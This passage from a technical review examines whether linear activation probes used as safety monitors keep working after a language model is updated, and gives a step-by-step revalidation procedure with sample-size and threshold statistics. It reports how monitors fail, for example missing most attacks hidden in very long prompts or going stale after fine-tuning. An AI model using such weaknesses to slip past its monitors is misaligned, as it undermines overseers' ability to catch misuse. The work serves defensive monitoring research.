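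Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found less reason to prefer a rotation. They moved probes between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model and compared a Procrustes rotation with a fitted linear map in twelve cases. In ten, the two did about equally well, with the rotation keeping 80% to 95% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC and the linear map 81% to 91%. In the other two, where sentiment probes were moved into Gemma, the rotation kept 57% and 76%, while the linear map kept 86% and 91%.

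Their results also show that the direction of the linear map matters. To move a probe, one fits a map from the new activations to the old and multiplies w by the map's transpose. The map from old to new works for a difference of means, but it generally works for a probe only if the change is a rotation. In Sadeghi and Becker's four tests into Gemma, using the old-to-new map left the probes close to chance, keeping at most 17%. Those models therefore don't appear to differ by a near-rotation, although errors in fitting the two maps may contribute to the gap between their results.

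### Why difference-of-means probes often travel best

Alpman and Altun compared a whole family of probes:

w(γ) = [(1 − γ)Σ + γ s I]⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ and Δμ are again the classes' scatter and the difference between their means, and s is the average variance per coordinate. At γ = 1 the direction is that of Δμ, and as γ approaches 0 it approaches that of Σ⁻¹Δμ, which is the best direction if Σ and Δμ are known exactly. The table gives the TruthfulQA AUROCs for the first 12 pairs.

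| γ | Target's own probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.853 | 0.602 |
| 0.1 | 0.904 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.739 |
| 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.824 |

The best setting for a probe used on its own model is therefore not the best for one transferred to another model. Inverting Σ divides the component along each principal direction by its variance, which gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. Those directions match poorly between models and are hard to estimate even within one. Probes fitted to separate halves of the training data had a cosine of only 0.08 to 0.18 with each other at γ = 0.3, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 at γ = 1.

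Logistic regression falls between the extremes, depending on its penalty. Cross-validation on the source model tends to choose a weak penalty because that works best there. Alpman and Altun predicted that logistic probes would catch up as the training set grew, but this happened on none of the four tasks, so noise in the estimates isn't the whole explanation.

Difference-of-means probes don't always transfer better. With anchors from several domains, logistic probes scored 0.944 on the prompt-injection test, while difference-of-means probes scored 0.887. Sadeghi and Becker found that difference-of-means probes failed whenever Gemma was the source or the target, although they worked well with Gemma in Alpman and Altun's tests.

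The advice may also matter less after an ordinary update. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so low-variance directions probably match much better than between separately trained models. Duan's probes used logistic regression, yet the ones for privacy and harmfulness recovered almost fully. A difference of means can also miss that the best direction has turned, as it did in the shear example.

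### Describing activations by their angles

The anchored probes of Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. Their input, called a relative representation, consists of the angles between an activation h(x) and those of k anchors:

r_i(x) = arccos( h(x) · h(a_i) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a_i)‖) )

To move such a probe to another model, one runs the anchors through that model and measures the angles there. The two models can have different widths, and rotating the representations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the angles.

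The method still makes an assumption about how the models differ. If we use the cosines instead of the angles, a linear probe with coefficients c_i computes

Σ_i c_i cos_i = v · h(x)/‖h(x)‖, with v = Σ_i c_i h(a_i)/‖h(a_i)‖

A linear probe on relative representations is equivalent to an ordinary linear probe on activations scaled to length 1, with a direction v built from the anchors. If every activation in the new model is a matrix A times the old one, then, apart from changes in length, the direction becomes Av. This preserves every probe's scores only if A is orthogonal. Relative representations therefore depend on the same assumption as Procrustes, but don't require computing the rotation.

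Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to choose a layer. They tested transfer within a pool of six models, and within a separate pool of four for mathematics. For each target, they used the probe that had transferred best among the other models in the pool, so they needed no labels from the target to choose it.

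| Property predicted | Standard probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

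The mathematics probe reads only the first 128 tokens of a solution. On average, it did as well on a new model as a standard probe trained on that model with labels.

Some transfers failed completely. Every TruthfulQA probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The transferred mathematics probe had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.79. Both models contained the information, but the transferred probes couldn't detect it. A developer without labels would have no direct way to notice the failure.

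Alpman and Altun tested the all-layer relative-representation method on their 30 pairs and found that Procrustes worked much better. Both methods used the same 600 SQuAD anchors. Logistic probes had a median AUROC of 0.820 with Procrustes and 0.712 with relative representations. For difference-of-means probes, the medians were 0.878 and 0.706. Scaling every layer to the same length before joining them raised the relative-representation median for logistic probes only to 0.735. Their implementation worked well within a single model, so an implementation error is unlikely to explain the gap.

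However, the comparison puts relative representations at a disadvantage. Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from the task's training data and chose among several source models, while Alpman and Altun used neutral sentences and averaged over pairs. Procrustes also improved when Alpman and Altun gave it anchors from the task's domain, but their head-to-head comparison used only anchors from SQuAD. The tasks differed too, since many of Bakker and Louizos's labels depend on the model's own answers. Procrustes looks like the better choice when only neutral text is available, but it is still unclear which method is better with anchors from the task's domain.

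We can learn little about rotation from the evidence for relative representations in updated checkpoints. The six-layer anchored probes that best survived refusal training kept the old model's anchor activations. Rotating the model changes the angles between new activations and old anchors, so insensitivity to rotation can't explain these probes' robustness. Recomputing the anchors in the updated model often made the probes worse. For example, in Qwen2.5-3B after LoRA training on 512 examples, it increased the AUROC loss from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

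### What a successful rotation shows

If a rotation repairs a probe, the information the probe needs has survived, and the anchors' movement shows where it went. The rest of the representation may have changed in other ways. In Alpman and Altun's tests, the rotation transferred probes best, although the models differed by more than a rotation. Rotation and scale left 59% of the anchors' variance unexplained even with 20,000 anchors, and the general linear map explained much more.

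A repaired probe can work well without closely matching the target's own probe. On the mathematics task, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.13, but the repaired probe kept roughly 95% of the above-chance AUROC.

A rotation that works for reading activations may also fail when the rotated activations are inserted back into a model. Alpman and Altun's preliminary experiments with this did not meet the criteria they had set in advance. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* had more success with monolingual models. The researchers took one model's activations for a concept, such as a country, rotated them and inserted them into another model to change which capital it named. Inserting activations from the same model worked 76% to 98% of the time, and rotated activations from the other model recovered most of that effect. Uninformative controls did no better than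 chance. This is stronger evidence of shared structure than probe transfer, because the receiving model had to use the rotated activations.

The number of probes a map repairs also matters. Some rotation can always repair a single linear probe, so repairing one is weak evidence about the overall change. A rotation fitted without labels that repairs several unrelated probes would be better evidence. Duan's maps were fitted without labels and repaired four unrelated monitors. If those maps were orthogonal, they would be fairly strong evidence that the change along the monitored directions was mostly rotation. Bakker and Louizos's single-layer results count against a pure rotation, but a linear change that includes a shift or some stretching would fit both studies.

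Repeating Duan's test with both an orthogonal map and a general linear map would help to show whether fine-tuning rotates or distorts the activations. If fine-tuning had only rotated and shifted them, the two maps should repair the probes equally well, given enough anchors, and the linear map should match held-out activations no better than the orthogonal map. If the linear map did better at both tasks, fine-tuning must also have stretched or sheared the activations in directions that the probes use.

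## What should be checked before a monitor is reused on an updated model?

Updating a model can shift a monitor's scores, rotate the direction that carries its signal, or remove part of that signal. Each problem needs a different repair, and a developer can usually distinguish them with a few measurements. The checks below assume that the developer did not train the updated model against the monitor.

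### The procedure

1. Before the update, save the old model's activations on the anchors, together with the probe's layer, token position, standardisation values and threshold. Realignment needs the old activations, and they take little space. For 600 anchors at one layer with 4,096 dimensions, they come to about 5 megabytes.
2. Classify the update. Quantization alone rarely harms probes, so a spot check is enough. Fine-tuning often does harm them, so it calls for the remaining steps. A model trained from new starting weights needs a new probe or an explicit map. A new chat template or default system message also counts as an update, because it changes the tokens before or around the one the probe reads.
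3. Run a labelled set of harmful and harmless texts through the new model and score them with the frozen probe at the old threshold. If recall and the false-alarm rate have both held, keep the monitor.
4. If either has changed, choose a new threshold from the new model's scores on harmless texts and measure recall again. If it returns to its old level, the ranking has survived and the monitor needs no other repair.
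5. If recall is still too low, the two classes overlap more along the old direction. Realign the probe, reset the threshold and test again. This works if the signal has moved to a direction that the anchors reveal.
6. If realignment fails, refit the probe with labels. The anchors may have missed the relevant directions, or the update may have moved the two classes differently.
7. If the refit probe fails too, treat the signal as lost at that layer and token. First fit a probe to the old model's activations on the same training texts. If that probe also fails, the labels are too few or too noisy, and the update may not be at fault.

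Each retest needs texts that the developer did not use to fit the probe or choose the threshold.

A signal lost at one token position may remain at another. In Cao and colleagues' models, the harmfulness signal weakened just before the answer but remained at the last token of the request. Another option is a separate text classifier. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes perform about as well as a classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, so a fairly small classifier could replace the probe while it is being repaired.

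Monitoring live traffic can't replace testing the probe on the labelled harmful texts in step 3. Kramár and colleagues combine their probe with a language model that reviews the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe is least certain. If an update moved the scores of ordinary prompts, that share would probably change and the operator would notice. But if only harmful prompts moved into the range that the probe clears without review, the share would barely change, because harmful prompts are rare.

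The labelled set should also cover every kind of attack the monitor has to catch. One linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. A test set with only short prompts would not have revealed this weakness.

### How many labelled texts are enough?

Suppose a monitor caught 90% of harmful texts before the update, and the developer wants to notice if recall has fallen to 80%. If p₀ is the old recall and p₁ the new one, the number of harmful texts needed is about

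n = [ z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false warning, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The required sample is therefore (0.494 + 0.337)² / 0.01, or about 69 harmful texts.

The developer needs a simple rule, such as a number of misses that triggers a closer look. The table lists such rules for four test set sizes.

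| Harmful texts | Investigate if the monitor misses at least | Chance of a false warning, recall still 90% | Chance of noticing, recall now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 | 4% | 87% |
| 200 | 28 | 4% | 99% |

With 20 harmful texts, the developer would usually overlook a doubling of the miss rate. A hundred texts is a reasonable minimum for detecting an increase of this size, and smaller increases require many more.

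The calculation assumes that the developer knows the old recall precisely. If not, and each checkpoint gets a different sample of texts, the test needs about 157 harmful texts per checkpoint. Running the same texts through both models requires fewer, because the comparison depends only on the texts where the monitor's results differ. Suppose the new model produces five new misses and no new catches. If new misses and new catches were equally likely, all five changes would be misses only once in 32 times. If the update makes the monitor miss a further 10% of harmful texts and catch no new ones, about 66 texts give an 80% chance of seeing at least five new misses.

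False alarms are rarer, so checking for them takes a larger sample, but harmless texts are easy to collect. To detect a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, the developer could run 1,000 harmless texts and investigate if at least 16 trigger an alarm. This rule gives a false warning about 5% of the time when the rate is still 1%, and detects a doubling about 85% of the time.

AUROC is a poor substitute for these counts. With 100 texts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a fall to 0.92 could be mistaken for noise. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, that fall cuts recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 50% to 37%. Similarly, *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) found that, across nine chat models, a safety probe combining all layers beat the best single-layer probe by only 0.014 in AUROC but by 7.9 percentage points in recall at a 3% false-alarm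 rate.

### Choosing a new threshold

To reset a threshold, the developer scores n harmless texts on the new model and sets the threshold at the k-th highest score. The expected false-alarm rate is then k/(n + 1), which is 1% with 999 texts and k = 10. The actual rate will typically be off by a fraction of about 1/√k, or roughly a third when k is 10. Reducing the error to a tenth of the 1% target takes about 10,000 harmless texts.

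The calibration texts also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. Alpman and Altun tested this in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* with difference-of-means probes. They set a threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble unsafe ones. Probes moved from another model flagged 31% of them. Probes trained on the target model itself flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the choice of calibration text rather than from moving the probe.

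They then calibrated on XSTest instead, repeatedly splitting its 250 safe prompts in half, setting the threshold on one half and measuring false alarms on the other. The false-alarm rate averaged about 5%. Even a useless scoring function would pass this test, because the two halves come from the same distribution. Telling whether a probe still works therefore requires measuring its recall at that false-alarm rate. Recall was 86% for the target model's own difference-of-means probes, 81% for transferred difference-of-means probes and 51% for transferred logistic probes.

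Real traffic also mixes conversations from different sources, and the false-alarm rate can differ greatly between them. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. They set its thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a mixed validation set. The table shows how the same thresholds performed on new conversations from each source.

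| Source of harmless conversations | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Real users' coding sessions | 0.6% |
| Synthetic conversations from automated attack tests | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a security-testing vendor | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of almost 9 points, but the overall spread is too large to be noise. If a model's users change along with the model, the false-alarm rate can change even when the activations don't. Scoring the same texts on both checkpoints separates the effect of the model update from the effect of the change in users.

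The developer should also count false alarms in the same unit before and after the update. Alfano and colleagues count them per conversation, because one false alarm can interrupt a whole session. If each passage has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a conversation of 50 passages has a 4.9% chance of at least one. If the updated model writes twice as many passages, the chance rises to 9.5%, even though the scores of individual passages have not changed.

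Live traffic can serve as the harmless sample if attacks are rare enough. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack and the monitor catches 90% of attacks. A threshold that flags 1% of all traffic then flags about 0.91% of harmless messages, which is close to the target. If one message in 100 is an attack, attacks make up most of the flagged 1%, so the threshold is too high and the monitor misses more attacks.

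### Which monitors to check first

A developer with many monitors, layers and model variants may not be able to test them all at once. Duan trained a predictor to rank them by how much AUROC each frozen probe was likely to lose. Its inputs are all available before anyone tests the new model:

- the model, monitor, layer and type of update, and whether the fine-tuning data concerned the property being monitored
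- the probe's original AUROC, calibration error and recall at fixed false-alarm rates
- the length of the probe's weight vector, the distance between the class means compared with the scatter, and how confidently the probe scored its training examples

None of these inputs measures the updated weights or activations.

Simple averages already predict a good deal, so Duan compared the predictor with eight lookup tables, such as the average loss for each combination of update and monitor. The results table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, with one category at a time left out of the training data.

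| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

Duan had set a gain of 0.05 as the threshold for success, and the predictor fell short of it on unseen models. The study had only two models, so the predictor was trained on one and tested on the other. Most developers would also be using the predictor on a model it wasn't trained on, since their model is neither of Duan's two.

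The gains for unseen updates and families are probably too high. Six of the twelve updates are three LoRA adapters, each in separate and merged form, and the two forms damage probes almost identically. Duan treats them as different updates from different families, so when one form was left out, the other stayed in the training data. The predictor's inputs include the purpose of the fine-tuning, which could let it match the two forms, whereas a lookup table keyed to the exact update could not.

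The predictor still saves effort by showing which cases to retest first. When Duan used it to choose which 30% of cases to retest, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the comparison methods did. But it isn't accurate enough to replace testing, and Duan recommends it for "triage, not certification". Its average error was about 0.024 in AUROC, almost half the 0.05 drop that counts as serious.

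### Refit by default if the texts still exist

Duan recommends realignment as the first repair after fine-tuning, because it needs no new labels. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available. The table compares the two methods.

| | Realigning | Refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Texts to run through the new model | a few hundred anchors or more | all the labelled training texts |
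| Labels for the repair | none | required, and new ones if they describe the model's behaviour |
| Needed from the old model | its activations on the anchors | nothing |
| Fitting | one map per layer, shared by several probes | one fit per probe |
| Best possible linear result | no better than the best refit probe | the best refit probe |
| Labels for testing | required | required |

For a small linear probe, realignment saves little work over refitting. Cao and colleagues fitted their probes to 864 texts, not many more than the 600 anchors that Alpman and Altun used, and both methods need a labelled test set. A poor result is also easier to interpret after refitting. If a refitted probe had enough labels and still performs poorly, that is evidence that the signal itself has weakened, whereas a realigned probe may perform poorly only because the anchors were unsuitable. A developer who still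 has the training texts should therefore usually go straight from step 4 to step 6.

Large probes take more work to refit, though most of it is computation. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on about a million labelled passages from 52,387 conversations, totalling some 2.1 billion tokens. A language model assigned the labels, often using several calls per passage, but the labels describe the text and can be reused with a new model. The researchers themselves ran conversations written by other models through Beam to get activations. If Beam uses 23 billion parameters per token, as its full name indicates, processing all the text again would take about 10²⁰ operations, or on the order of 100 GPU-hours. Storing one layer's activations at 16 bits per number would take about 22 terabytes.

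Using fewer texts would reduce these costs but also make the probe less accurate. Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving at a million training passages. Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and they designed probes that could learn from short prompts alone.

A refit probe is also a new classifier with its own errors. Kramár and colleagues train each probe from 100 random starting points and keep the one that does best on validation data, because individual runs can differ substantially. A nonlinear probe may miss different attacks after refitting, even if it is refit on the same texts. Penalised logistic regression avoids this source of variation because it has a single best solution for a given training set.

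Realignment makes more sense than refitting when the training texts are gone or only a few labels remain. When Alpman and Altun moved probes between separately trained models, the probes did only as well as ones fitted on about 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. With more labels than that, refitting did better. Refitting may need more labels to do better after an ordinary update, because the two models are much more alike.

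Alpman and Altun found that combining the old direction with a few new labels clearly helped on only one of four tasks. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests another way to use scarce labels. In its tests on spam and honesty, probes trained on one to ten positive examples plus many negatives did better on average than probes trained on equal numbers of each. Having a language model produce extra positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Since harmless texts are plentiful, a developer may be able to refit a probe with very few confirmed attacks, although testing it would still take about a hundred.

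A developer can also realign a probe as soon as the new model has processed the anchors, and use it until the refit probe has passed its tests.

### What developers say they do

No developer appears to have published a procedure for carrying a deployed probe over to an updated model. The main text of Kramár and colleagues' paper explains how Google's researchers designed their probes, chose thresholds and tested for attacks, but not what they do when Gemini changes. To keep the results from depending on a single group of users, they trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product and used traffic from another to choose the threshold and test the probe. The same precaution would suit revalidation after a model update.

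Alfano and colleagues describe their probe as specific to one model and list transfer to other deployed systems as an open problem.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes in "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring. The next layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has red teams try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are useful for step 3 because a developer can run the same texts through every new checkpoint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If a model is fine-tuned further between those stages, its probes need checking at each stage.

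Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with external classifiers. An external classifier takes text as input, so a change in the model's internal coordinates can make a probe stale without directly affecting the classifier. If the two disagree more often after an update, the probe is worth checking early.

The same paper describes a two-stage design in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. If the first classifier is a probe, extra false alarms mainly add computation. Missed attacks matter more because they never reach the second classifier. The developer should therefore check the probe's recall first, and can set its threshold low enough to leave a margin for any recall lost in the next update.
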